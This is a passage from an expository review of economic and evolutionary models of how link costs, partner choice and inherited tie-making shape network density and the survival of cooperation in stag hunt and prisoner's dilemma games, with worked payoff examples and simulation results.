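The models give the same result at a cost of 3.5 and different results over most of the range below it. To see why, suppose that ties cost 1, everyone hunts hare, and everyone has a tie to everyone else. Two players then switch to stag by mistake. If they can revise their ties before their behaviour, they cut their ties to the hare hunters, each of which gives them a loss of 1, and keep the tie to each other, which gives each of them 3. They then have no reason to go back to hunting hare. Any other player who switches by mistake can join them, so the group grows one member at a time.

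The reverse can also happen. If two players in a population of stag hunters switch to hare by mistake, the stag hunters cut them off. The two keep their tie, which brings each of them 2, and neither would gain by switching back alone. Two mistakes are enough to start the change in either direction, so the two conventions are equally hard to leave.

In Jackson and Watts's model, the risk-dominant convention is the only outcome when the link cost is so low that even mismatched partners both gain. This condition never holds in this stag hunt, because a lone stag hunter earns zero and so loses from a link at any cost. If a lone stag hunter earned 1, everyone would hunt hare at any cost below 1.

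Jackson and Watts attribute the difference between the models to one-sided ties, which let players connect to anyone they like. Staudigl and Weidenholzer attribute it to timing. They credit Goyal and Vega-Redondo with showing that players must be able to change their behaviour and ties together for a high cost to select only the efficient convention. A player who can change both at once can leave its old partners for a more profitable group, so the whole population follows once that group is large enough. The timing explanation looks stronger because Goyal and Vega-Redondo report in the working-paper version of their article (2003) that their findings still hold when both players have to propose a tie.

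### Limits on the number of ties

A cap on ties can have the same effect as a high cost, much as in Bilancini and Boncinelli's model, because a hare hunter can no longer make up for a lower payoff per partner by having more partners. Staudigl and Weidenholzer show that if each player can initiate ties to fewer than half of the others, players settle on the efficient convention even when ties are free. In the stag hunt with 101 players and free ties, any cap up to 66 is low enough. But hunting stag with 66 partners yields a payoff of 264, compared with 300 from hunting hare with 100 partners, so this cap also leaves everyone worse off.

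The result depends on players earning only from the ties they pay for. In *Lock-in through passive connections*, Cui and Weidenholzer (2018) let players also earn from ties that others set up to them, and found that the two conventions can coexist. Suppose each player can pay for one tie, and a hare hunter already has an incoming tie from another hare hunter. If it switches to stag and links to a stag hunter, it earns 4 from the new partner and nothing from the old one. If it stays with hare, it earns 6 from two partners, whatever they hunt. A hare hunter with no incoming tie would switch, because it would earn 4 instead of 3. Players can therefore be stuck with the poorer convention because of partners they did not choose.

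### When cooperation decides who pays

All of these models fix in advance the cost each partner bears for a tie. *Exploitation and Cooperation in Networks* (Galeotti and Meléndez-Jiménez, 2004) instead makes dividing that cost a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two researchers with a joint project must both work to keep it going, but each would rather leave the work to the other. If both cooperate, they share a moderate cost. If both defect, each bears a higher cost, perhaps because the project runs late. If only one cooperates, that partner bears the whole cost and the other bears none.

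In Galeotti and Meléndez-Jiménez's model, players form permanent ties by mutual consent at the start. Each player has information that is useful to everyone else. Information travels along chains of ties without loss, so a player can benefit from others it has no direct tie to. In every period, partners decide whether to share the upkeep of their tie and whether to pass on information. Since ties are permanent, a player punishes a cheating partner by withholding information and defecting in turn. The model uses a stricter version of pairwise stability, in which a player can consider dropping several ties at once when the network forms.

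Connecting everyone costs least when there is only one route between any two players, because a second route adds cost but no new information. Eleven players therefore need ten ties. Suppose each player's information is worth 1 per period to each of the others, two defectors pay 3 each for their tie, and a lone cooperator pays the full 4. One-sided payment is then cheaper in total than sharing if two cooperators would pay 2.5 each (4 instead of 5), but more expensive if they would pay only 1.5 each (4 instead of 3).

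One-sided payment works under the widest range of conditions in a star, where the only ties are between one central player and each of the others. In a star with ten outer players, each outer player gets information worth 10 through its only tie and pays 4 for that tie, leaving 6, while the centre pays nothing and keeps all 10. The outer players accept this because the centre can cut any of them off from everyone else. In other networks with ten ties, some players could cheat one partner and still get information through another for a while.

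An outer player that refuses to pay saves 1 immediately, by paying 3 instead of 4, but loses information worth 10 from the next period on. It therefore keeps paying as long as it values the next period at least a tenth as much as the present one. If players could not use information as a threat, one-sided payment would not last, because the paying partner would always do better by defecting.

A line, where each player has ties to one or two neighbours, supports equal sharing under the widest range of conditions. If players pay 1.5 for each of their ties, the centre of a star with ten ties would pay 15 for information worth 10, so it would prefer to have none. In a line, nobody pays more than 3. The player most tempted to cheat is the one next to the end, which can defect on the end player and still receive information from the rest of the line for one more period. This player cooperates,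 according to Galeotti and Meléndez-Jiménez's formula, if it values the next period at least 26% as much as the present one. The threshold would be 50% if players could punish cheating only by defecting.

The argument for the line depends on information passing through as many as nine intermediaries without loss. Galeotti and Meléndez-Jiménez note that if information loses even a little value at each step, the efficient network is a star in both cases. With equal sharing, each tie would then cost the player at the centre 1.5 and bring in information worth at most 1, so that player would not agree to the ties.

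## How costly ties keep networks sparse and contain defection

Players who work out their best reply in a prisoner's dilemma defect no matter how much ties cost, but players who copy successful partners sometimes end up cooperating. In computer simulations of this copying, Hanaki and colleagues found more cooperation when ties cost enough to keep the network sparse.

### How the simulation works

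Each player starts a run with no partners and a random level of trust, and is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. In every period, each player plays the game with all its partners, adds up its payoffs and subtracts the maintenance cost *ck*^α. It then revises its behaviour with one fixed probability and its ties with another.

A player who revises its behaviour copies the player with the highest earnings after costs. A player with no partners has nobody to copy, so the program sets its behaviour at random.

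A player who revises its ties is equally likely to start by trying to cut one or by trying to create one. If that attempt fails, it tries the other. The rules for comparing costs and payoffs, described above, stay fixed, so players cannot evolve to become more or less willing to form ties. A player can start only one change per period, though others may also try to form a tie with it or cut an existing one.

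The candidate for a new tie is either a partner of one of the player's partners or a random stranger, and the modellers set the probability of each. Among partners of partners, those who share more partners with the player are more likely to be chosen. The error rate of 0.005 applies to decisions about ties as well as behaviour.

In each run, Hanaki and colleagues gave the population 10,000 periods to settle, then took averages over the next 5,000. Their main set had 10,000 runs with 1,000 players each. They fixed R at 1, S at 0 and P at 0.1, and drew the other parameters at random, with T and α each between 1 and 2 and *c* between 0 and 0.1.

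The upper limit on *c* is P, the payoff from mutual defection. If the first tie cost more than P, defectors would have no reason to keep ties to one another and would end up isolated. The program would then turn half of them into cooperators each time they revised their behaviour. The limit prevents this artificial rise in cooperation, but it also excludes flat costs between P and R, where only cooperative ties are worth keeping, from the simulations.

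### More cooperation, and steadier cooperation

On average, 27.4% of players cooperated. The most common result was almost no cooperation, but the other runs covered the whole range up to nearly full cooperation. Letting players choose their partners was therefore not enough to make cooperation likely.

Hanaki and colleagues then divided the runs by cost. Runs with α of at least 1.5 and *c* of at least 0.01 counted as high-cost, and all others as low-cost. Average cooperation was 37.4% in the high-cost group and 19.2% in the low-cost group, which also contained most of the runs with no cooperation.

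These labels mainly reflect how fast the cost rises with degree. In the low-cost case where *c* is 0.1 and α is 1, every tie costs 0.1, and a cooperator would accept any number of known cooperators. In the high-cost case where *c* is 0.1 and α is 2, the first tie costs the same, but the cooperator stops at five. The high-cost group is broad. At its lower edge, where *c* is 0.01 and α is 1.5, a cooperator would still accept ties to all 999 other players if they cooperated.

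To measure the effect of cost within the high-cost range, Hanaki and colleagues ran another 10,000 simulations there and fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much the result changes when one parameter rises by one unit and the others stay the same. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of the share of cooperators over time. Since *c* varies by only 0.09 in this range, the table also shows the change each coefficient implies from the bottom of the range to the top.

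| Parameter | Coefficient for share of cooperators | Change over the range | Coefficient for volatility | Change over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.316 | +0.028 | −1.963 | −0.177 |
| α, from 1.5 to 2 | 0.048 | +0.024 | −0.277 | −0.139 |

Raising both parameters across their full range adds only about five percentage points to cooperation, while the two cost groups differ by 18 points. Most of the gain seems to come from leaving the range where players can form almost unlimited ties. Beyond that range, a higher cost mainly makes cooperation steadier. The temptation payoff, T, has a much larger effect, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers predicted cooperation by 83 points.

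The effect on volatility is also more reliable than the effect on cooperation. In a further 20,000 runs, which varied whether mutual partners pass on information, the coefficient of *c* for cooperation fell to 0.124 and that of α fell to 0.007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for volatility barely changed, at −1.705 for *c* and −0.249 for α.

As a check, Hanaki and colleagues split the first 10,000 high-cost runs into four groups by how much cooperation they produced. The coefficient of *c* was positive in three groups, but in runs with between 25% and 50% cooperators it was −0.30, and the coefficient of α was slightly negative too. These negative estimates are hard to interpret because sorting runs by the result the regression is meant to explain can distort them. For example, a rise in cost that takes cooperation from 40% to 60% moves the run into another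 group. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every increase in cost raises cooperation.

Cooperation also rose with population size, climbing steeply from a low level at 100 players and levelling off at around 1,000. This is unusual, since cooperation without central enforcement generally gets harder in larger groups. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that it happens because larger populations are sparser at the same cost. Under a cost of 0.025*k*^1.75, a cooperator stops adding ties at 65, which is about two thirds of a population of 100 but less than 7% of a population of 1,000.

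### Why well-connected networks crash

When the cost of a tie was lower, cooperation often rose to nearly 100% and then collapsed. Hanaki and colleagues trace these crashes to players' mistakes. If a tenth of 1,000 cooperators revise their behaviour each period, an error rate of 0.005 produces a new defector about every two periods, so a cooperative network has to contain a defector thousands of times in a single run.

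Suppose *k* ties cost a player 0.05*k*² and everyone is a cooperator with ten partners, the most a cooperator will accept at that cost. Each player earns 10 − 5 = 5. When one player defects by mistake, it earns 14 − 5 = 9, and each of its partners earns 4. The defector is now the highest earner it can see, so it has no reason to switch back.

A defector's partners can leave it or copy it. When a partner revises its behaviour, it looks at all its partners at once and copies the defector, but when it revises its ties, it has only a one-in-ten chance of picking the defector. If players revise their ties ten times as often as their behaviour, the partner is about equally likely to leave first or to copy first.

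If ties cost 0.025*k*^1.75 and everyone has 65 partners, the chance of picking the defector falls to one in 65. A partner then has only about a 13% chance of leaving before it next revises its behaviour. The defector also gains 26 per period from its mistake instead of 4, and 65 players can see what it earns.

A mistake by a hub does the most damage, because it exposes the most players to a high-earning defector. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result in another model where players copy their best-earning neighbour and can change partners. The simulated populations developed a hierarchy with a few high-earning "leaders" whom many others imitated. These leaders kept cooperation high and stable, but disrupting one of them could set off a cascade of changes through the network.

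Besides keeping fewer ties, players could contain defectors by revising their ties faster. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) tested this in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, keeping the total number of ties fixed. Their players copy one partner at a time, partly by chance. A player who is dissatisfied with a defecting partner can redirect the tie to one of that partner's other partners. The model assumes this dissatisfaction, so players don't need a maintenance cost to give them a reason to leave.

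With 1,000 players and an average of 30 ties each, cooperators took over once players adjusted their ties more than about four times as fast as they changed their behaviour. This held even with T = 2 and S = −1, the harshest payoffs in the study. The required speed rose with the average number of ties because each player had more ties to adjust. Dense networks can therefore sustain cooperation if players leave defectors quickly enough, and a high cost of forming ties is most useful where players are slow to leave.

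Hanaki and colleagues also found more cooperation when players revised their ties more often. Other researchers disagree on whether faster revision is always better. In some models, cooperation emerges above a threshold speed, while in others, intermediate speeds produce different results from either extreme. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, reproduced both patterns in a single framework by changing the rules for imitation and partner choice. They consider the competing assumptions equally valid, and suspect that many of these effects appear only because simulations and experiments stop after a limited number of rounds.

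### How cooperators recruit defectors

Containing defectors doesn't explain how cooperation recovers after a crash. Once everyone defects, each tie brings in only 0.1, so when *k* ties cost a player 0.05*k*², players cut their ties until they have at most one. Some become isolated, and a few of those turn into cooperators at random. These new cooperators have to convert defectors for cooperation to spread.

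In Hanaki and colleagues' example, a cooperator, A, has three cooperating partners who have no other ties. A then forms a tie with B, an isolated defector. The table shows what each player earns per period when T is 1.4 and ties cost 0.05*k*².

| | Before A and B meet | While B defects | After B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.55 | 2.20 | 3.20 |
| Each of A's other partners | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
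| B | 0 | 1.35 | 0.95 |

While B defects, A earns 3 from its other partners and nothing from B, and pays 0.8 for four ties, which leaves 2.2. B earns 1.4 and pays 0.05, which leaves 1.35. B can see only A, whose total is higher, so B copies A when it next revises its behaviour, even though B earns more per tie than A and more in total than A's other partners.

When B switches, its payoff falls from 1.35 to 0.95, because it copies A's behaviour without getting A's partners. B doesn't switch back, because A now earns 3.2 and is still the only player B can see. The group's total earnings rise to 7, from 5.4 before A and B met.

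This happens only if three conditions are met. A must accept B without knowing that B defects, which at this cost requires a trust in strangers above 0.35. B must revise its behaviour before A drops it, and A has a one-in-four chance of picking B each time it tries to cut a tie. B must also have few other partners. A defector with four cooperating partners earns 4.8, but a cooperator with at least one defecting partner can earn at most 4 at this cost, so none of those four partners could convert the defector.

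A high link cost helps contain defection by leaving defectors with few ties, though cooperators still need more ties than defectors do. But if cooperators have too many ties, one that defects by mistake can start a crash in cooperation.

Recruitment also depends heavily on how players learn. B switches to cooperation only because it copies the player with the highest total earnings. If it instead worked out what it would earn by cooperating, or compared earnings per tie (0.55 for A and 1.35 for B), it would keep defecting. People do imitate success in this rough way, but someone who had just cheated a business partner might well notice that the partner was richer for other reasons.

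In *Prisoner's dilemma on co-evolving networks under perfect rationality*, by Biely, Dragosits and Thurner, each player chooses whatever it expects to give it the highest payoff in the next period, instead of copying others. The payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting on a cooperator, and −1 for being the only one to cooperate. Only cooperators can create new ties, up to six per period in the main example, so players cooperate to gain partners.

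Six new cooperating partners would bring in 18, while defecting gains 1 from each existing partner. A player whose partners all cooperate will therefore keep cooperating only while it has fewer than 18 ties. When all players revised their choices at once, the average number of ties swung between about 4 and 13, and cooperation rose and fell in cycles. The swings were smaller when only some players revised in each period. Having many ties led to defection in this model too, but the reason was that well-connected players had too little to gain from new partners, not that others copied them.

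### Why introductions through friends lowered cooperation

The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1988 that people cooperate more readily when their friends also know one another. In the high-cost simulations of Hanaki and colleagues, however, predicted cooperation was 11 percentage points lower when all introductions came through mutual partners than when all were random.

Such introductions create closed groups, in which everyone has ties to everyone else, and give players information about how a candidate behaves. Hanaki and colleagues separated these effects by running the model with and without the information. Closed groups accounted for about three fifths of the fall in cooperation and information for the other two fifths.

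Closed groups make defectors harder to convert. If B were tied to A's three other partners as well as to A, it would earn 4.8 instead of 1.35. A would still earn 2.2, so B would keep defecting and all four cooperators would have reason to copy it. Closed groups also make defection harder to contain, because a cooperator who drops one defector may still be tied to others who have copied that defector. In a tree-like network, cutting a single tie can separate a defector from a whole group of cooperators.

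Information about how strangers have behaved reduces cooperation because it makes cooperators too effective at avoiding defectors. A cooperator who knows that a player defects will refuse to link with that player. This is the right choice for the cooperator, but the defector then never sees how much a well-connected cooperator earns, and so keeps defecting. When Hanaki and colleagues removed introductions through friends and told players how each stranger had last behaved, cooperation fell by about nine points.

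Suspicion, on the other hand, raised predicted cooperation by about five points compared with the open condition. In the suspicious condition, only dealings with strangers affect trust. Pairs of cooperators tend to stay together, so defectors are overrepresented among those looking for partners. A player who judges strangers by its friends therefore trusts strangers too much and takes on too many ties. Suspicion limits the number of ties, much as a higher cost does, but still lets cooperators meet some defectors.

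Hanaki and colleagues suggest that online markets such as eBay grew quickly for similar reasons. Feedback scores and the freedom to choose trading partners protected honest traders, while a willingness to deal with newcomers brought more people in. They didn't test this interpretation with data from eBay.

Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, reached the opposite conclusion about friends of friends. They studied populations in which individuals can replace bad partners without changing the overall distribution of ties. A single cooperator was more likely to take over a population of defectors when individuals chose replacements from among a trustworthy partner's partners than when they chose at random.

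The two results probably differ because the models start with different numbers of cooperators. When cooperation starts from a lone cooperator, the first few cooperators mainly need to find one another and stay together, and introductions through friends help them do that. In Hanaki and colleagues' model, about half the population cooperates at the start, and cooperation then has to spread outwards by converting defectors.

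Kun and colleagues also found that a takeover was most likely when individuals had an average of about 14 to 18 partners, rather than the fewest possible. A single defector can break up a group of cooperators when individuals have few partners, but such groups rarely form when they have many. In these comparisons, however, the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation in proportion to the average number of partners, so individuals with 16 partners received four times as much from each act of help as individuals with four. The result is therefore weak evidence against keeping networks very sparse.

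### More cooperators can mean lower payoffs

A higher share of cooperators doesn't necessarily leave the population better off. Across simulations by Hanaki and colleagues, the share of cooperators and the average payoff after costs had a correlation of 0.48, so they tended to rise together but often did not. Players in a sparse network cooperate more reliably, but they have fewer partners, and each tie costs more.

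For example, when ties cost 0.05*k*², a cooperator can earn at most 5 per period, which takes ten cooperating partners. When ties cost 0.025*k*^1.75, a cooperator with 65 cooperating partners earns 27.8. If a population could reach that level, it would have to cooperate only 18% of the time to match the best possible average in the network with costlier ties, even if everyone earned nothing during crashes. Real runs would fall short of both maximums, but the gap is large enough that the population with less costly ties could crash often and still earn more on average.

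Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, found this trade-off in a model where ties have no cost. In each step, a newcomer replaces a random member of the population. The newcomer picks a role model, favouring high earners, and usually copies its behaviour. It forms a tie with each of the role model's partners with probability *q*. A low *q* keeps the network sparse, so the model can separate the effect of sparseness from the effect of cost.

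In simulations with 100 individuals, where the benefit to a partner was three times the cost to the helper, cooperation was most stable when *q* was around 0.6. The network then consisted of separate groups, so defectors had difficulty spreading between them. Switches between full cooperation and full defection were about a hundred times rarer than when *q* was 0.75. But individuals had few partners and earned little.

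At higher values of *q*, cooperators built a large, well-connected network and earned much more, until defectors invaded and took over. The network then broke up, and a small group of cooperators rebuilt it. When *q* was close to 1, almost everyone had ties to everyone else, and defectors dominated, as they do in a well-mixed population.

Cavaliere and colleagues also derived a formula for when cooperators outnumber defectors on average, assuming a large population, rare changes of behaviour and only a slight preference for high-earning role models. If *v* is the population size multiplied by 1 − *q*, the benefit of helping must exceed its cost by a factor of more than

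(3 + 3*v* + *v*²) / (2*v* + *v*²).

Sparser networks make cooperation possible at much smaller benefits. The benefit has to be 1.11 times the cost when *v* is 10, 2.33 times when *v* is 1, and nearly 16 times when *v* is 0.1. In the simulations, though, total earnings were highest close to the value of *q* at which the population switched most often between cooperation and defection.

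## How selection for more ties undermines cooperation

In the simulations of Hanaki and colleagues, players' willingness to form ties is fixed. Natural selection can change it, though, if offspring inherit it from their parents, as Akçay (2018) simulated in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*. Cooperation spread easily in sparse networks, but its success favoured individuals with more ties. This made the networks denser, and defectors then took over.

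### One death and one birth at a time

The model keeps the population at a constant size, which is 100 in the main simulations. Each step has four parts:

1. One individual dies at random, and its ties end.
2. Another individual becomes a parent. Each extra unit of payoff makes an individual 10% more likely to be the one.
3. The newborn behaves as its parent does, except that one birth in 1,000 produces a switch between cooperation and defection.
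4. The newborn forms a tie with its parent, with each of the parent's partners with probability p_n, and with each other member of the population with probability p_r.

Individuals in the model never change their behaviour. Nobody can refuse a tie from a newborn, and each tie lasts until one of the two individuals dies, so cooperators cannot cut ties with defectors. They can avoid defectors only through the way the network forms.

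The rules for ties come from Ilany and Akçay (2016), in *Social inheritance can explain the structure of animal social networks*. They reasoned that young mammals meet their mothers' associates by staying close to their mothers. Their model reproduced the spread of degrees and the clustering in networks of spotted hyenas, rock hyraxes, bottlenose dolphins and sleepy lizards. Models in which animals chose partners by their traits produced too little clustering. Akçay puts the values that fit animal networks at about 0.5 to 0.8 for p_n and no more than 0.1 for p_r.

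Wild baboons partly fit the model. Roatti, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2023), in *Social network inheritance and differentiation in wild baboons*, found that young baboons inherit their mothers' networks but associate more with others of their own age and sex as they grow older. The model leaves out this later change because its individuals choose partners only at birth.

Ilany and Akçay calculate the average degree from the fact that, in the long run, births must add as many ties as deaths remove. For a population of N individuals, this gives

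average degree = (N − 1)(1 + (N − 2)p_r) / (N − 1 − (N − 2)(p_n − p_r)).

The table applies the formula to 100 individuals. The last column shows how many of a newborn's ties are random, as opposed to ties with its parent or its parent's partners.

| p_r | Average degree if p_n = 0.5 | Average degree if p_n = 0.8 | Random share of a newborn's ties if p_n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 4% |
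| 0.01 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 24% |
| 0.05 | 10.6 | 22.9 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 17.9 | 35.2 | 45% |

Small changes in p_r have large effects because the probability applies to almost everyone in the population. When p_r is 0.05, a newborn forms more than four random ties.

### What cooperators give and what ties cost

In Akçay's model, a cooperator divides a fixed total benefit, B, equally among its partners. For example, a monkey with an hour a day for grooming can give six partners only ten minutes each. A cooperator also incurs a fixed cost, C, however many partners it has. Defectors provide no benefit and don't incur C. Both types incur a maintenance cost, C_link, for each tie. Akçay notes that the game is a special case of Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model.

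Suppose everyone has the same degree, *d*. As before, let *p* be the share of a cooperator's partners who cooperate and *q* the share of a defector's. Each cooperating partner gives B/*d*, so a cooperator earns

*p*B − C − *d*C_link

and a defector earns

*q*B − *d*C_link.

Cooperators earn more than defectors if *p* − *q* is greater than C/B. With B = 2 and C = 0.5, the values in Akçay's main example, the difference has to exceed 0.25. The link cost doesn't affect this comparison because both types bear it, so it can help cooperators only indirectly, by changing the shape of the network.

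### How cooperation destroys its own network

Akçay first made ties free and gave everyone the same fixed values of p_n and p_r. Cooperation lasted only when p_r was low. When p_r is low, a newborn has ties mostly to its parent and its parent's partners, who tend to be relatives and so behave as it does. The value of p_n made little difference unless it was very high, which made the network so dense that cooperators lost their advantage.

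He then let newborns inherit both probabilities from their parents. In one birth in 100, a mutation changed p_n by a small random amount, typically about 0.01, and p_r could mutate in the same way. A rise of 0.01 in p_r gives a newborn about one more random tie. The 200 runs had no cost for ties and started with p_r at 0.001, p_n at 0.5 and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

Cooperators quickly took over in most runs, and in a population of cooperators almost any tie brings a benefit. Suppose a newborn forms a random tie with a cooperator who had two partners and now has three. The newborn gains 2/3, which makes it nearly 7% more likely to become a parent. This resembles the argument for accepting everyone when ties are free, but individuals don't need to work anything out, because those who form more ties leave more offspring. Akçay told Omnia that it is like a situation where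 "everyone is handing out candy" and it pays to collect from everyone without being selective.

As p_r rose, more ties connected unrelated individuals, so cooperators and defectors came to have similar partners. Once the difference between *p* and *q* was too small to cover the cost of cooperating, defectors spread and cooperation collapsed.

After cooperation collapsed, p_r kept rising, though under weaker selection, because a free tie to a defector does no harm. The few cooperators that appeared by mutation therefore faced a dense network, where they could not spread. In contrast, p_n drifted without a clear trend.

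### The break-even degree

A cost per tie can stop p_r from rising. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a random tie leads to a cooperator with probability *x*. If that partner has *d* ties, counting the new one, the newborn gains *x*B/*d* on average and pays C_link. The tie is worthwhile while

*x*B/*d* > C_link, or *d* < *x*B/C_link.

The right-hand side is the break-even degree. When B is 2 and everyone cooperates, random ties give a net benefit until partners have 20 ties each if C_link is 0.1, or five if C_link is 0.4. If half the population cooperates, these limits fall to 10 and 2.5. When ties are free, there is no limit as long as anyone cooperates.

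The formula also suggests how cooperation can recover when ties are costly. If everyone defects, *x* is zero and every tie is a loss, so selection should favour individuals with fewer ties. The network then becomes sparse enough for cooperators to spread again.

To test the effect of costs, Akçay ran simulations for 100,000 generations and averaged the last 80,000. For a given benefit B, cooperation tended to become more common as the link cost C_link rose. At moderate and high link costs, raising B from a low level first increased cooperation, then reduced it.

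The two conditions above help explain this reversal. A larger benefit lowers the assortment that cooperators need, but it also raises the break-even degree. The table assumes that C is 0.5 and everyone cooperates.

| B | Difference between *p* and *q* that cooperators need | Break-even degree if C_link = 0.2 | C_link that keeps the break-even degree at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.2 |
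| 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 20 | 0.8 |

When B rises from 1 to 2, the required difference falls by 0.25. When B rises from 3 to 4, it falls by only about 0.04, yet the break-even degree still rises by five. Beyond some point, increasing the benefit leads to more random ties without making cooperation much easier to sustain. The link cost must then rise in proportion to the benefit to keep the network equally sparse. Average p_r rose with B in the simulations, as expected from this reasoning.

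### Cooperation at a net loss

A new tie can lower the total payoff. A cooperator gives away B in total whether it has two partners or twenty, so another tie only redistributes the benefit. If a cooperator with four partners gives each of them 0.5, adding a fifth reduces each share to 0.4. The new partner gains 0.4, the other four lose 0.4 between them, and the two newly linked individuals each bear the cost of an additional tie.

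As long as every cooperator has at least one partner, the average payoff in the population is therefore

*x*(B − C) − average degree × C_link.

With B = 2 and C = 0.5, cooperators in a population of cooperators earn 1.5 each before link costs. If C_link is 0.4 and everyone has three ties, each keeps 0.3. With five ties, the break-even degree, link costs rise to 2 per individual and each ends up with −0.5, which is worse than the zero earned in a population of defectors with free ties.

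The cost of ties at the break-even degree equals the whole benefit of cooperation whatever the value of C_link, because a higher C_link lowers that degree in the same proportion. Cooperators have a net benefit only if selection stops p_r from rising before the population reaches the break-even degree. Selection may well do so, since a cooperating newborn with more ties also gives less to its parent and other relatives.

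This loss occurred in Akçay's simulations. When B was 2, average fitness was lower at a link cost of 0.4 than with free ties, even though cooperation was more common. As C_link increased from zero, average fitness first fell and then rose. A likely reason is that a small cost leaves the network dense, so individuals incur it on many ties while it protects few cooperators, whereas a larger cost leaves fewer ties that incur it. Akçay suggests that selection between groups could favour costly forms of bonding because they help sustain cooperation, but a net loss in fitness would weaken that argument.

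He found two conditions under which cooperation survived with a better return. In one, some other pressure keeps p_n high, for example because young animals cannot avoid meeting their mothers' partners. Offspring are then more likely to inherit any random ties their parent has, and they incur the link-formation cost of those ties. Raising p_r from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 1.7 ties to the average degree if p_n is 0.5, but 3.8 if it is 0.8. Selection therefore keeps p_r lower. A high p_n helps cooperation in this case, although a very high p_n harmed it when the probabilities were fixed.

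The other condition is an extra benefit that only pairs of cooperators receive. Akçay divides this benefit, D, by the product of the two partners' degrees. A cooperator with *k* cooperating partners, each of whom has *d* ties, gets *k* × D/(*kd*), or D/*d*. Its own number of ties cancels out, so forming more ties doesn't increase this benefit. In the simulations, a larger D lowered the link cost needed to maintain cooperation. Average fitness also rose, but the networks became very sparse.

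### When every tie brings the same benefit

The break-even degree exists because a cooperator with more partners gives less to each. Suppose instead that a cooperator gives *b* to every partner and pays *c* for each, as in the donation game. A random tie then brings a cooperator

*xb* − *c* − C_link.

The partner's degree no longer matters, so the fiftieth tie is worth as much as the first. Two cooperators gain from a tie if *b* is greater than *c* + C_link. In that case, when nearly everyone cooperates, each additional random tie is also profitable, and selection keeps raising p_r. If C_link is greater than *b* − *c*, even two cooperators lose from a tie with each other.

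For example, let *b* be 3 and *c* be 1. At a link cost of 1.5, a cooperator gains 0.5 from each cooperating partner, or 25 from fifty. At 2.5, it loses 0.5 on each. A constant cost per tie cannot make the first few ties profitable and later ones unprofitable. Akçay reports that link costs did not rescue cooperation in this version of the model.

Hanaki and colleagues also assume a constant benefit per tie, but their players stop adding ties because each new one costs more than the last. A network can stay sparse either because the benefit per tie falls with degree or because the cost rises. In Akçay's model, every tie has the same cost, so it remains unclear whether a rising cost would sustain cooperation when the benefit is constant.

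Which version is more realistic depends on what cooperators provide. Akçay prefers a fixed total when some individuals have far more partners than others, since an animal cannot keep increasing the help it produces. That assumption suits help that takes time, like grooming. It fits less well when a single act, such as an alarm call, can help any number of partners equally.

### Dense networks that fall apart and recover

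Cavaliere and colleagues also assume a constant benefit per tie, but cooperation in their model repeatedly recovers after a collapse. The main difference is that their newcomers are all equally ready to form ties, though a cooperative network still becomes denser.

In the main example, a newcomer forms a tie with its role model with probability 0.6 and with each of the role model's partners with probability 0.85. If the role model has *k* partners, the newcomer starts with 0.6 + 0.85*k* ties on average. When everyone defects, everyone earns zero and is equally likely to be a role model. The average number of ties per individual then settles near four, the value at which *k* = 0.6 + 0.85*k*. When everyone cooperates, individuals with more partners earn more, so newcomers copy them more often and start with more ties.

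When defectors invade, the network breaks up only after they have taken over, because the old, well-connected individuals take time to die and be replaced by newcomers with fewer ties.

Recovery begins slowly, because a lone cooperator earns no more than anyone else, and less than any defector tied to it. If a newcomer copies it by chance and the two form a tie, they can earn more than the defectors around them. From then on, the numbers of cooperators and ties grow together.

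Cavaliere and colleagues compare this cycle to colonies of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in which some cells produce a substance that holds the colony together. Mutants that don't produce it can spread until the colony breaks up, after which the remaining producers may build a new one. The example shows that such a cycle is plausible, but it doesn't show that copied ties cause it.

In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, the network becomes sparse when cooperators disappear, so cooperation can soon start again. In Akçay's model with free ties, individuals inherit a high p_r and keep forming random ties after cooperation collapses. He reports that populations therefore spend more time with little cooperation.

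Inherited tie-making can be slow to reverse in other settings too. Smolla and Akçay (2019), in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, kept the inherited p_n and p_r but replaced cooperation with skills that individuals learn from their partners. Rewarding mastery of a single skill produced dense networks in which everyone knew the same few skills, while rewarding a wide range of skills produced sparse ones, so selection does not always favour more ties. When Smolla and Akçay switched the reward from mastery back to range, p_r remained high in some populations.

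### Partner choice as a safeguard

One objection to Akçay's result is that individuals in his model cannot choose whom to help or leave. In simulations by Santos and colleagues, cooperation survived if players moved their ties away from defectors quickly enough. If individuals could recognize cooperators, they could form more ties without losing assortment.

Akçay replies that such models assume choosiness. When 99% of a population cooperates, a choosy individual avoids only one defector for every hundred partners it considers, so selection does little to remove mutations that reduce choosiness. Once enough of these mutations accumulate, defectors can return. He notes that in earlier models of pairs, choosiness lasted only if mutation or immigration kept individuals varied enough to make choosing worthwhile.

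This reply is a prediction that Akçay did not simulate. The outcome depends on whether choosiness disappears before a few new defectors make it useful again. If defectors keep appearing at a low rate, the population might stay choosy indefinitely.

*Information Cascades and the Collapse of Cooperation* (Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues, 2020) added imperfect partner choice to the model of Cavaliere and colleagues. A newcomer receives a noisy signal about each candidate and accepts those whose signal falls below a threshold. The table shows what three thresholds imply, given the paper's distributions.

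| Threshold | Cooperators accepted | Defectors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (cautious) | 24% | 2% |
| 0 | 76% | 24% |
| 1 (lenient) | 98% | 76% |

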